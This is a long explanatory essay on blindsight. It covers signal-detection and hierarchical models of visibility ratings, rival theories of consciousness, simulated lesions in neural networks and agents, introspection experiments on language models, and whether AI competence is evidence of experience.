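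### Three kinds of model for visibility ratings

Lau's group tested the same general idea on healthy people. In *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, Maniscalco and Lau (2016) showed participants a ring of eight identical shapes, all squares or all diamonds, for 33 milliseconds, followed by metacontrast masks. They used eight delays between the onset of the shapes and the onset of the masks (SOAs), from 0 to 117 milliseconds, with 100 trials at each. After naming the shape, participants rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-step scale.

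At an SOA of 17 milliseconds, people named the shape about as well as at 100 or 117 milliseconds, but rated it much less visible. At every SOA, their visibility ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than standard signal detection theory predicts. Maniscalco and Lau fitted 26 models to the data to see which could reproduce both results.

In single-channel models, people name the shape and rate its visibility from the same sensory evidence. Dual-channel models have a conscious and an unconscious channel, each with its own noise, and visibility ratings come mainly from the conscious one. In hierarchical models, people name the shape from the evidence at an early stage, and a later stage produces the rating from a copy of that evidence that has become weaker, noisier or both. Maniscalco and Lau scored each model with an Akaike weight, which is higher for a closer fit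 and lower for extra adjustable parameters. The weights of all 26 models add up to 1, so each can be read as that model's share of the support.

| Kind of model | Number tested | Combined share of the evidence | Share per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-channel | 4 | 13% | 3% |
| Dual-channel | 10 | 18% | 2% |
| Hierarchical | 12 | 69% | 6% |

The hierarchical models did best overall partly because there were more of them, as Maniscalco and Lau acknowledge, but they also did best per model and when only the best model of each kind was compared. In the best model, the later stage adds a fixed amount of noise, and the evidence weakens more before reaching that stage at short SOAs than at long ones. This explains why people gave low ratings to the shapes at 17 milliseconds even though they could name them.

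The best single-channel model accounted surprisingly well for the difference in visibility. It assumed that signal and noise were both larger at long SOAs, which is also why condition B produces more confidence than condition A in the earlier grating example. But it couldn't explain why the ratings tracked accuracy so poorly. If ratings and answers are based on the same evidence, the ratings should track accuracy as well as that evidence allows. The model also implied that people's evidence was less noisy when target and mask appeared together than when they were 100 milliseconds apart, which Maniscalco and Lau find unlikely.

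They fitted the models to data from 20 of the 59 people they tested. They first dropped 20 people whose scores were unsuitable for modelling, such as those below chance at some SOA, and then kept the half of the remaining people with the largest gaps between accuracy and visibility. This selection is less of a problem than it sounds, because they chose the participants before fitting any model and the main conclusions held with all 59, although data from people with small gaps did little to distinguish the models.

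Participants always named the shape before rating it, so the evidence might have faded before they gave the rating. If so, people who took longer to give the rating should have shown more fading or more late noise. But fading was unrelated to the time taken, and people who took longer had less late noise.

In all 26 models, visibility ratings drew only on the evidence about shape. If Jannati and Di Lollo are right about the fused figure and the separate outline, people may rate the outline as clearer because of features that do not help them tell a square from a diamond. Ratings that partly reflect such features would also track accuracy poorly. A single visual process could then produce both of the results that the single-channel models could not explain, with no later stage to degrade the evidence.

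The bigger difficulty is that the winning model predicts ratings, which leaves open how its later stage relates to experience. A higher-order theorist reads that stage as the one that makes perception conscious. Someone who thinks experience arises in the visual cortex can also accept the model, and say that in the later stage people examine an experience they have already had and prepare to report it. Maniscalco and Lau associate the dual-channel models with a workspace model from 2009, but a workspace theorist could instead treat the late stage as the workspace, which sometimes receives a poor copy of what the visual areas hold.

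Some results also show the opposite pattern to blindsight. In *Blind Insight* (2014), Scott, Dienes and colleagues analysed 450 people who judged whether items followed a set of hidden rules. They used some of the answers to identify people who were at chance. On their remaining answers, these people were still at chance, but they were more confident when right than when wrong. A later stage that receives only a degraded copy of the evidence behind the answers could not produce this difference in confidence, because that evidence contained nothing useful. The task involved learning rules, not seeing, so the result does not refute Maniscalco and Lau's account of vision. But the "blindsense" patients, who rated stimuli differently from blanks while failing to discriminate or even detect them, would pose a similar problem in vision if that finding holds up.

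### Equal scores from unequal signals

The inference from equal accuracy to equal first-order processing is the weakest step in the argument. Michel and Lau, who defend blindsight as a real loss of awareness, accept that matching only GY's discrimination scores was "arguably not enough", because two stimuli can be easy to tell apart and yet hard to detect. GY detects still targets less well than his forced choices predict, so he may be worse at telling whether anything is present in his blind field than in his sighted field. That could be a first-order difference. Michel and Lau would attribute it to his detection criterion, and the equal scores are consistent with both explanations.

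Studies of confidence in healthy people suggest the same conclusion. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 studies in which people were more confident in one condition without being more accurate. The largest group of studies raised the overall strength of the stimulus, as Samaha's and Koizumi's experiments did. In these studies, the first-order signals clearly differ between conditions, and accuracy stays equal only because the extra strength does not help people answer the particular question they are asked.

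Rahnev concludes that several mechanisms produce such gaps. Some experiments found the reverse effect. People judging whether an array of patches was redder or bluer overall were less confident, but equally accurate, when the average colour was stronger and the patches more varied. A higher-order theory can accommodate a result in either direction by adjusting how the later stage reads the signal, so each result is weak support for it.

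Attention is the most contested case. In 2011 Rahnev, Lau and others reported that, when accuracy was matched, people rated stimuli as more visible if they were not attending to them. Lau's group treated this as evidence that a later stage of processing can inflate experience beyond what the senses supply. But in 2025 a large collaboration between researchers with opposing views concluded the opposite, that attention raises visibility more than accuracy. The 2011 result therefore supports higher-order theories less firmly than it seemed to.

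### Lost feedback or failed broadcast

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a rival to higher-order theories, explains blindsight without higher-order representations. On this theory, signals sweep forwards from V1 through the other visual areas in the first 100 to 200 milliseconds, and each area picks out its own features without awareness. The later areas then send signals back to the earlier ones, including V1, and this exchange produces experience. Signals that bypass V1 can still travel forwards through the other areas, which gives GY the information for his guesses, but there is no V1 to send signals back to. Lamme expects the frontal lobes to matter only for reporting and using what one sees.

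This fits type 1 blindsight well. It also predicts that patients will keep simple features such as movement but lose whole scenes, because the exchange between areas puts features into context. Patients who do experience something are harder to explain. Derrien and colleagues consider whether feedback to V2, the area next to V1, could explain the vaguer feelings, but point out that there is no evidence of such loops in these patients and that losing V2 does not greatly damage awareness. In 2007, GY saw flashes of light in his blind field when researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate the movement areas on both sides of his brain. That is hard to reconcile with the view that awareness requires feedback to the V1 serving that field, unless loops through his healthy hemisphere can substitute for it.

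In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when activity in a sensory area grows strong enough to "ignite" a network that links the frontal and parietal cortex and makes it available to the whole brain. Morales and Lau (2018), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, describe a version in which a conscious and an unconscious stream process the same stimulus in parallel. If the conscious stream fails to reach its threshold, the unconscious one can still supply an answer when the person is pressed for one. The usual explanation for blindsight is that small circuits in the visual system survive but have lost the connections they need to ignite the wider network. In 1997, researchers scanning GY found activity in the dorsolateral frontal cortex when he was aware of a stimulus but not when he was unaware of it. Both workspace theorists and higher-order theorists expect this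 result.

In Fleming's simulations, going from "absent" to "present" produces a large burst of activity, because many different perceptions count as "present" and very few count as "absent". A higher-order model may therefore also explain ignition, the burst of brain activity that is the main evidence for a workspace.

Derrien and colleagues prefer the workspace account, but think patients lie along a spectrum according to which connections survived. They also suggest that patients' criterion is high because the brain discounts signals from a region where it expects none. Patients often say that the blind field is like the space behind their head. Ko and Lau instead suggest that the criterion is high because the brain has not learned that its signals have changed. These explanations are nearly opposite, and following patients from the first weeks after a stroke could distinguish them. If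 Ko and Lau are right, patients should be most cautious at the start, when the brain's estimate of its own signals is most out of date. If Derrien and colleagues are right, patients should become more cautious as they get used to being blind on one side.

### From confidence to experience

All of these models, higher-order or not, are tested on what people report and how confident they are. In *Deflating inflation*, the philosopher Greyson Abid argues that Lau's group reasons in a circle. The group cited blindsight as evidence that confidence reveals experience, and cited Ko and Lau for the claim about blindsight. But Ko and Lau had chosen to study criteria and confidence because these "presumably reflect the disturbed nature of conscious awareness". Their model therefore already assumed the link between confidence and experience that blindsight was supposed to support.

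Abid also argues that confidence can be high without visual experience and low when vision is intact. A person with their eyes shut may be very sure of what is in front of them, and a student who has just read Descartes may doubt every perception without any loss of sight. Abid accepts that seeing something usually makes a person more confident that it is there, but confidence has many other sources, so more confidence does not imply more experience.

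The one-way link from experience to confidence gives some support to inferring missing experience from low confidence, as in blindsight, but none to inferring richer experience from higher confidence, as in the experiments on healthy people. Even the inference about blindsight is doubtful for GY, who bet high as often in his blind field as in his sighted one.

Higher-order theorists can reply that if awareness is simply a favourable judgement made at a later stage of processing, then ratings produced at that stage are the best possible evidence of awareness. This reply is consistent, but it uses the theory to interpret the data, so it cannot be evidence for the theory.

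If Phillips's degraded-vision hypothesis is right, blindsight involves no perception without awareness for higher-order theories to explain, or for rival theories to explain by lost feedback or failed broadcast. Ko and Lau's model could still describe GY's answers correctly, because it fits them equally well whether he does not experience the signals below his criterion or experiences them but does not report them.

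### Results that would separate the theories

The accounts differ most clearly on what would have to change for a patient with blindsight to become aware of things in the blind field.

| Account | What is missing | What should bring awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-order | A later check that accepts the signal as real | Retraining the check, with no change in the visual areas |
| Global workspace | A signal able to set off the wider network | Stronger links to frontal and parietal cortex, which should also let the patient use the information more freely |
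| Recurrent processing | Feedback to V1 | New feedback loops between visual areas, whatever the frontal lobes do |
| Degraded vision | Normal strength and quality, but not awareness | Nothing, since less cautious answers would reveal awareness that is already there |

An experiment could try to retrain GY's criterion without improving his vision. He would do many yes/no trials with still targets, and the experimenter would tell him after each one whether a target had been there. If Ko and Lau are right, he should answer "yes" more often, approaching the rate expected from his forced-choice scores, while those scores and the activity in hMT+/V5 stay the same.

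More "yes" answers would not be enough, because the degraded-vision hypothesis predicts them too, and GY could learn to say "yes" to a hunch. So the experimenter would also repeat Stoerig and Barth's matching test, in which GY rejected every visible pattern in his sighted field as a match for a still target in his blind field. If he began to accept a faint pattern after the training, his experience would have changed along with his answers, although the signal in his visual areas had not. This would be strong evidence for a higher-order theory and hard for recurrent processing theory to explain. If he said "yes" far more often but still rejected every pattern, the training would have changed only how he answers.

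Higher-order theories are harder to separate from workspace theory, since both involve the prefrontal cortex. Morales and Lau point to two differences. Workspace theory requires strong activity across frontal and parietal areas, while higher-order theories require only a specific and perhaps subtle computation in the prefrontal cortex. And if awareness means that information is available throughout the brain, as workspace theory holds, people should be able to do more with a stimulus they are more aware of, even when they identify it equally well. Higher-order theorists expect much smaller benefits. Koizumi's and Samaha's teams found none for controlling actions or for memory, which slightly favours the higher-order side, but the differences in confidence they produced were small. A better test would use a difference in awareness as large as the one between GY's two visual fields. Asked to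 name the quarter where a patch was not, GY succeeded in his sighted field but not in his blind one, as workspace theory would predict. However, the experimenters did not match accuracy between the two fields. Repeating the test with stimuli he can locate equally well in both would show whether the extra ability comes with awareness or just with a better signal.

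## Can a blindsight-like split be built into a machine?

Researchers can switch off one part of an artificial neural network, test it, restore it and try another part, which nobody can do with GY's brain. These networks are programs whose layers of simple units adjust their connections during training until the outputs match the right answers. Two research projects have imitated blindsight by damaging such networks so that they still answer well but their confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

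### Confidence learned from examples

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained networks with two outputs. One identified what an image showed, such as a handwritten digit, and the other estimated the probability that this answer was right. The second output learned from feedback on whether the network's answers were correct.

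Even undamaged networks showed something like relative blindsight. When the team doubled a digit's contrast and raised the noise to match, the networks' confidence rose but their accuracy stayed at about 55 per cent (guessing would give 10). The team traced this to the training images, because the difference in confidence changed when they trained new networks on a different mixture.

| What varied among the training images | Confidence for strong, noisy digits at equal accuracy |
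| --- | --- |
| Contrast and noise, independently | 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast only | 0.27 higher |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Contrast and noise, always in the same ratio | No different |

If only contrast varies, high contrast predicts a correct answer, so the network learns to rely on it, but if contrast and noise always rise together, contrast doesn't predict accuracy. A gap in confidence at equal accuracy can therefore arise when the network applies a sensible rule to images the rule doesn't suit. If people's confidence works this way, practice on matched stimuli should shrink the gap that Samaha's team found.

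### Damaging the first layer

To imitate the loss of V1, Webb's team took 100 networks trained to tell two digits apart and multiplied the activity in the first layer by 0.01. The remaining 1 per cent stood for signals that reach the cortex by other routes. The team then tested the networks at five levels of contrast.

The team measured the confidence output with meta-d′, which puts metacognitive sensitivity on the same scale as d′. Meta-d′ equals d′ if confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the answers, and is zero if confidence is unrelated to whether the answers are right. In undamaged networks the two were about equal. After the damage, d′ was still high, but meta-d′ was about zero. Confidence also fell, and it was spread almost the same way for right and wrong answers. The team reset the cut-offs for "high" confidence after the damage, so the low ratings alone do not explain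 the result.

They argue that a single variable underlies both the answer and the confidence. In undamaged networks, its sign gave the answer and its size gave the confidence, so −2 and +2 meant different digits with equal confidence. On this account, answers and confidence can split without a second, unconscious channel or a separate monitor.

Weakening the first layer harms confidence much more than answers, probably because the network needs units that switch on at a threshold to work out the variable's size regardless of its sign. Signals at a hundredth of their normal strength would rarely cross that threshold. The confidence output would then rise steadily from one digit to the other, so it would be no higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Shrinking the variable would not by itself make confidence uninformative, because larger values would still mark the answers more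 likely to be right.

Like the brain in Ko and Lau's model, the damaged network applies rules that it learned from stronger signals. But the team did not let the networks learn after the damage, whereas GY has had decades to adapt to his. The next step could be to continue the training with the first layer still weakened. If confidence soon became informative again, the model would fit a recent injury better than GY's.

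Damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex impairs insight while sparing accuracy. A simulated lesion to the layer just before the network's two outputs did not reproduce this pattern, although adding noise there did reduce meta-d′ more than d′. Webb and colleagues suggest that the network lacks brain features that may matter, such as feedback connections.

### Removing a self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built the monitor into his agents from the start. The agents were small programs that moved around a grid, received one of two noisy cues and later reported which one. Each had a workspace, a four-slot memory that made information available to the rest of the program. A second module, the self-model, received 89 numbers describing the agent's own state, including its memory and the actions it was about to choose, but had no direct view of the grid.

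Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that always took the right action. He trained a confidence output to predict whether the agent's next report would be correct. He then replaced the self-model's output with zeros and retested the same agents. The figures are averages over 20 separately trained agents.

| | Self-model working | Self-model removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reports | 88.5% | 88.2% |
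| Type 2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when right | About 0.54 whether right or wrong |

Type 2 AUROC is another measure of metacognitive sensitivity. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. "Type 2" here means a judgement about one's own answer and is unrelated to type 2 blindsight.

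Suppose someone gives three right answers with confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the type 2 AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. If all five ratings were 0.54, every pair would tie and the AUROC would be 0.50. Dividing the original ratings by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because only their order matters.

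The damaged agents were less like GY than the AUROC suggests. In Phua's task, confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong. An agent with its confidence fixed at 0.54 would bet every time, whereas GY often bet low. At 88.2 per cent correct, that agent would gain about 0.76 points per trial, and knowing exactly when it was right would raise this only to 0.88.

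### What the designer put in

Phua's result follows almost entirely from the agent's wiring. The confidence output read only from the self-model, so removing the self-model stopped it from varying. The part that chose the agent's reports read directly from the workspace, and Phua designed it this way so that accuracy would survive the removal.

Phua calls the result a double dissociation, but that would also require damage that harms the answers and spares the insight. When he switched off the workspace and left the self-model working, type 2 AUROC fell to 0.49. The agents did learn something he had not wired in. Their self-model reduced its 89 inputs to about two independent quantities, which predicted correctness better than a standard compression method did.

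The experiment would be a better test if the confidence output could read from both the workspace and the self-model during training. If removing the self-model still destroyed the agent's insight, the agent would have come to depend on monitoring itself even though it had an alternative. As it stands, the result does not favour higher-order theories, because any theory in which answers and confidence take separate routes predicts the same outcome.

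The split in Webb's networks is more informative because nobody designed it. Both outputs read from the same layer, and the damage was at the input end of the network. The result shows that one weakened signal can be enough to produce good answers with uninformative confidence, though not that this happens in patients.

Both projects reproduce uninformative confidence but not the other signature of blindsight described in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025), which is yes/no detection that is worse than would be expected from forced-choice performance. The networks and agents always had to choose between two possible stimuli and could not answer that nothing was there, so they could not deny seeing something they had correctly identified.

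### Similar tests on large models

The closest parallel to such a denial comes from language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) worked out the pattern of activity that goes with a concept such as "death" in a model with 32 billion parameters. They added this pattern to the model's middle layers while it processed the start of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

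The probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. The team also used the logit lens, which converts the activity in an intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if processing stopped there. A few layers before the end, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent, but dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

When the team gave the model a text beforehand explaining how it might detect an injection, it answered "yes" 39.9 per cent of the time after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. The text improved detection as well as any readiness to say "yes", since d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2. Without any text, asking whether a concept seemed especially salient raised accuracy to as much as 68 per cent, against 50 for the original question. GY's map of his blind field changed in a similar way when the wording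 changed from "see" to "aware".

The comparison with blindsight is still loose. Reading a signal from a model's middle layer is like scanning a brain, whereas GY makes the choice himself. The explanatory text also had the opposite effect on one larger model, lowering its accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. A closer test would inject a concept into one of two passages and make the model choose which one, as in two-interval forced choice. A model that chose well while denying that it detected the concept would be much more like GY.

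Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a pattern nearer to blindsense. They injected 821 concepts into two much larger models. Depending on the layer, one model reported an injection on up to 54 per cent of trials but named the right concept on at most 14 per cent. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the team ran only 30 such trials on one model and 50 on the other. Like the patient SL, the models could often detect that something had happened without identifying it. The reports are not wholly trustworthy, because one model also said it felt as though it had hands on 29 per cent of trials with the same kind of injection.

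Other studies look for separate signals behind answers and confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 model rate its confidence in answers it had already given. They took the model's internal activity from just after a low-confidence answer and copied it into the same point after a high-confidence answer. This lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also held information beyond the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. However, the answers were already fixed, so the experiment could not have made them worse. It also measured how much confidence changed, not whether confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

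Some models show poor insight without any damage. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), most models answered accurately, but their ratings of question difficulty predicted their own mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60. This is weak evidence of a split, because a model might rate a question as hard for students and still be sure of its own answer. Gemma's direct confidence ratings reached an AUROC of 0.71 in Kumaran's study. Results can also depend on the measure. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) warns that the usual ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is not well defined for open-ended questions, and replacing it changed the ranking of the four models tested.

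Models that process images can also fail in almost the opposite way to blindsight, by describing something that was never there. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a simple classifier could tell from the internal activity of nine such models whether an image was blank, with at least 99 per cent accuracy, yet models still made up answers about blank images. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models asked to count the ribs in a medical scan rarely mentioned an odd object on it, but usually did when asked to describe everything. This isn't blindsight either, because leaving something out while doing another task is different from denying it.

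### Function without a verdict on experience

A functional account of blindsight explains a patient's answers and reports by which signals the brain loses and which it keeps. Researchers can test such an account in a neural network. When Webb and colleagues applied a specified form of damage to one, it still answered well, but its confidence no longer indicated whether its answers were right. If its confidence had stayed informative, they would have needed another explanation.

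The same experiment cannot test whether the damage removed an experience, because it measures only outputs. Meta-d′ was high before the damage and about zero after it, but that counts as a loss of awareness only if confidence that tracks accuracy indicates awareness in a network. The numbers would be the same if the network had never experienced anything. Phua says his agents are not conscious, even though they pass tests derived from theories of consciousness, and he limits his claims to how information becomes available for report and action.

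In *Relating Blindsight and AI*, Bensemann, Bao and colleagues (2021) assume that artificial networks have no visual experience. They look to patients' errors for what experience adds to sight, so that designers can build those abilities into networks. But patients lose most of their visual signal along with the experience, so their errors cannot show what experience alone contributes. The review's main evidence is that networks classify objects better when they start with a map of where people tend to look. That supports building in attention, which a network might have without experience.

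More accurate self-reports would not remove the problem. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses what is going on in their own mind but has no experience of looking inward. With GY, researchers can at least compare his reports about the blind field with those about the sighted field, where nobody doubts that he sees. They can't make that comparison with any part of a network, because it is uncertain whether even an undamaged network experiences anything.

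## What does performance without awareness imply for judging AI systems?

AI systems now do many things that people do consciously, and it is tempting to treat this as a sign that the systems have experiences. Blindsight gives a reason to resist that inference:

1. People with blindsight can tell stimuli apart without being aware of them.
2. So being good at a task does not guarantee awareness of the things the task is about.
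3. So an AI system's success at a task does not establish that the system experiences anything.

Morales and colleagues argue against equating awareness with sensitivity (d′). They point to blindsight patients and to artificial systems that tell images apart but are, in their view, unlikely to be conscious. For the claim about machines, they rely on Dehaene, Lau and Kouider's *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017).

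Dehaene and colleagues think "consciousness" can mean two things, both distinct from unconscious processing. One is global availability, which lets a person use a piece of information for any purpose, including reporting it. The other is self-monitoring, such as knowing how likely one is to be right. In their example, a car's fuel light comes on, but the car drives past petrol stations because no other part of it uses the signal. With global availability, the navigation system would respond to the signal. With self-monitoring, the car would also keep track of what it can do, such as finding a petrol station on its map.

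People can do a lot of skilled work without awareness. They read the word "four" faster after a digit "4" has flashed too briefly to notice, and they can learn from rewards linked to cues they did not see. Dehaene's team concluded that the neural networks of 2017 mostly did this kind of work, however well they performed.

*Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems combining several kinds of input already meet some definitions of consciousness based on global availability. Some language models can also rate their confidence with moderate success. The blindsight argument doesn't depend on machines lacking these abilities, because it concerns what success at a task can show about awareness.

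The argument removes one reason for thinking a system has experiences, but gives no reason for thinking it has none. GY answers correctly about discs in both his blind and sighted fields, and he sees the ones in his sighted field. You can't tell from his correct answers alone which field a disc was in.

### How much competence should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how evidence that proves nothing can still count for something. It multiplies the odds one started with by a likelihood ratio:

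new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the system has experiences) ÷ P(evidence if it has none)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has experiences, which is odds of 1 to 9.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely either way | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Three times likelier if the system has experiences | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
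| Three times likelier if it has none | 1/3 | 1 to 27 | 4% |

For an AI system, success at a task probably belongs near the first row, because developers train a system until it succeeds, whether or not it has experiences. If a system with experiences had a 95 per cent chance of passing an exam and one without them had a 90 per cent chance, a pass would raise the probability that a system has experiences only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. In a person, a correct answer about a disc is strong evidence of seeing it, because people who answer correctly without seeing are rare.

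Many successes together may also be only weak evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence from the second row would raise the probability to 50 per cent, but one system's scores on a hundred tests are not independent, because the same training produced them all.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests language models on knowledge of themselves, of other people and of their situation, and the newest models keep setting records. It treats "awareness" in this sense as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because awareness is widely thought to be a prerequisite for consciousness. But meeting a prerequisite is weak evidence of consciousness if systems without experiences can meet it too. The paper also defines awareness as the perception or knowledge of an object or event. By that definition, GY is arguably aware of discs that he says he is not aware of.

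Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, avoid the problem by using "awareness" only for a system's ability to take in, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They would assess a swarm of firefighting drones this way without making any claim about whether the drones feel anything.

### If the patients see after all

The argument loses its main human example if Phillips is right that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. The unnoticed digit is less vulnerable to this objection, but some sceptics doubt all such cases. In *Unconscious perception reconsidered* (2018), Phillips questions whether people perceive anything unconsciously. On one traditional philosophical view, to perceive a thing is to be consciously related to it, so unconscious perception hardly makes sense. Phillips also criticises attempts to define perception in a way that leaves the question open.

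*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* takes the milder position that researchers have overestimated unconscious perception because they overlooked partial awareness. For example, a person may notice a shape's colour but not its outline, and then report the shape as "not seen". The review accepts that blindsight may exist, but argues that people's intuitions about which abilities go with which experiences are more reliable than psychologists have assumed.

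Even if the sceptics are right that people experience everything they deliberately respond to, competence in a machine would be evidence of experience only if whatever links competence to experience in people were also present in the machine. People have very similar brains, so a link that holds in one person probably holds in another. A pocket calculator multiplies better than almost anyone, yet few people think it experiences numbers. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* assumes that chatbots lack consciousness, though people may still treat them as conscious.

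The conclusion about AI can be supported without blindsight, but it would then rest on the judgement that devices like calculators experience nothing, which someone inclined to think machines have experiences could reject. Blindsight is a better example because the evidence comes from people who know what seeing is like and say that blindsight is different.

### Superblindsight

Blindsight patients seldom use the visual information they detect unless someone asks about it, and they usually guess between a few simple options. Today's AI agents, by contrast, can carry out long tasks and decide for themselves what to do next. Perhaps blindsight shows only that simple, prompted judgements can occur without experience, while flexible and self-directed competence is still good evidence of experience.

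Ned Block, who distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness, imagined a patient with "superblindsight" who learns to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field. The knowledge that there is an X there then simply comes to him, much as some people know the time without looking at a clock. He can reason about the X and act on it, but says that this is nothing like seeing an X on his sighted side. If he is right, he has access to visual information without visual experience. His thought that there is an X may well be conscious, but Block's claim is about the visual state that gives rise to the thought.

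Block did not think that anyone has superblindsight, and found its absence striking. A defender of the objection can therefore argue that patients who lose visual experience also lose the flexible use of visual information, which suggests that experience makes flexible use possible. Block considers this a fallacy because the patients have lost both experience and access, and the loss of access is enough to explain why they seldom act unprompted on what is in the blind field.

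Block makes a similar criticism of the philosopher John Searle, who discussed people who kept walking home or playing the piano during an epileptic seizure, but only mechanically. Searle took them to be unconscious and inferred that consciousness makes behaviour flexible. Block replies that nothing shows they had stopped experiencing their surroundings, and that their clearly impaired thinking could account for the mechanical behaviour.

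Block's reply shows that the patients' limits are poor evidence that flexibility requires experience. It does not show that flexible behaviour is possible without experience, and the only example offered is imaginary. *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) argues that even the imagined patient would not be a case of access without experience, and proposes a narrower definition of access.

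The nearest real case may be TN, a man who lost V1 on both sides and could still walk past obstacles. Humphrey, who examined him, reports that TN could also recognise facial expressions and identify colours, though he said he had no visual sensations anywhere. Unlike other patients, he commented on what was in front of him without being asked. Humphrey thinks most patients don't realise how much they pick up on the blind side because normal sight on the other side dominates, and TN had no normal sight left.

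TN is only one patient, and his case is open to the same dispute as GY's. A patient who remarks on colours without being asked may see them, but poorly, and the main evidence against this is his own denial that he sees them.

### Humphrey on sentient machines

Humphrey draws a conclusion about machines from cases like TN's. He distinguishes cognitive consciousness, in which a central system has an overview of selected information and uses it to make decisions, from sentience, which he limits to felt sensations such as the taste of salt or the pain of a bee sting. He thinks AI already has versions of cognitive consciousness. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 311*), he said a machine with cognitive consciousness alone might be interesting to deal with, but we would not need to give it rights.

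In Humphrey's evolutionary account of sentience, simple animals moved in response to light or chemicals, and their brains later kept track of the commands for these movements as a record of what was happening to them. As outward reactions became less useful, the commands turned inward and acted on the brain's own map of the body. This created a feedback loop, and Humphrey suggests that activity in the loop settled into complex patterns that the animal experiences as sensation. He suspects that this happened only in mammals and birds, partly because warm nerves conduct signals faster, which makes such loops easier to sustain.

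Humphrey also extends his argument from blindsight to frogs. Helen, the monkey without V1, used visual pathways outside the cortex to reach for peanuts, as a frog does to catch ants. He says there was nothing it was like for Helen to see, so there is probably nothing it is like for a frog to see.

Humphrey's conclusion goes further than the three-step argument, which never concludes that experience is absent. Nobody could ask Helen what she experienced, so even his starting point is inferred from human patients. Frogs, unlike Helen, never had a visual cortex, and their midbrain may do things that a monkey's does not. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on his evolutionary account, which he admits is at best partly right.

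On that account, a machine's cleverness is irrelevant to whether it is sentient, but the right kind of feedback loop might matter. *Seeing and somethingness* allows that engineers might one day build sentience into a machine. For animals, it suggests looking for behaviour such as seeking out sensations for their own sake and using one's own mind to understand what others feel. These signs would be hard to interpret in a language model because it has learned from so much human writing about pleasure and sympathy.

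### Reports learned from people

To find a split like blindsight in an AI system, researchers would need reports they could trust to some degree.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) explains why a language model's reports about its own experience are suspect. People write about their experiences, and developers train models on that writing. The models then produce first-person sentences, which readers interpret by drawing on their own experience. A model could therefore write fluently about its unease at being erased whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence would be little evidence that it did. A denial would be no better as evidence, since developers can also train a model to say that it has no feelings.

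Khadangi adds that a person's reports count as evidence because so much else supports them, including behaviour, brain activity and shared biology. A language model lacks most of this support, and it has no counterpart to GY's sighted field.

Competence still does not establish experience, and this problem also rules out the obvious alternative evidence, the system's own reports. Nobody can therefore diagnose blindsight in an AI system by noting that it performs well and denies having experiences. Tom McClelland, a philosopher interviewed by Thought Economics, concludes that we do not know whether AI could be conscious, or even how to find out.

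Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, propose a way to make reports informative again. To check whether someone has seen a particular coin, one can describe one side and ask them to describe the other. Similarly, if a machine described general features of experience, such as its unity and the difficulty of putting it into words, without having learned them from anyone, it would presumably know them from its own experience. Li and Zhang exclude current language models because their training data is full of such descriptions.

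The test would be difficult to run, because a system that can hold a conversation has usually learned from human writing, and removing the philosophy from that writing would still leave traces of people's inner lives. A machine might also be unable to describe its own internal codes because of how it was built. If it reported this, it would seem to describe a feature of experience, but its design would be enough to explain the report.

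### Indicators drawn from theories of consciousness

Another approach looks at how a system works instead of what it achieves or says. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) describes a list of 14 "indicators" that a team led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long drew up in 2023. These are properties that are important in scientific theories of consciousness, and a system that has them should be more likely to be conscious. The team found no existing system with more than a few of the indicators, but thought engineers could probably implement most of them with the techniques of the time. Members of the group have since updated the approach.

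In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers used similar considerations, listing features that language models seemed to lack, including a global workspace, signals that pass back and forth between processing stages, models of the self and the world, and unified agency. He expected later systems to acquire most of these, and put the chance that successors to language models would be conscious within a decade at 25 per cent or more.

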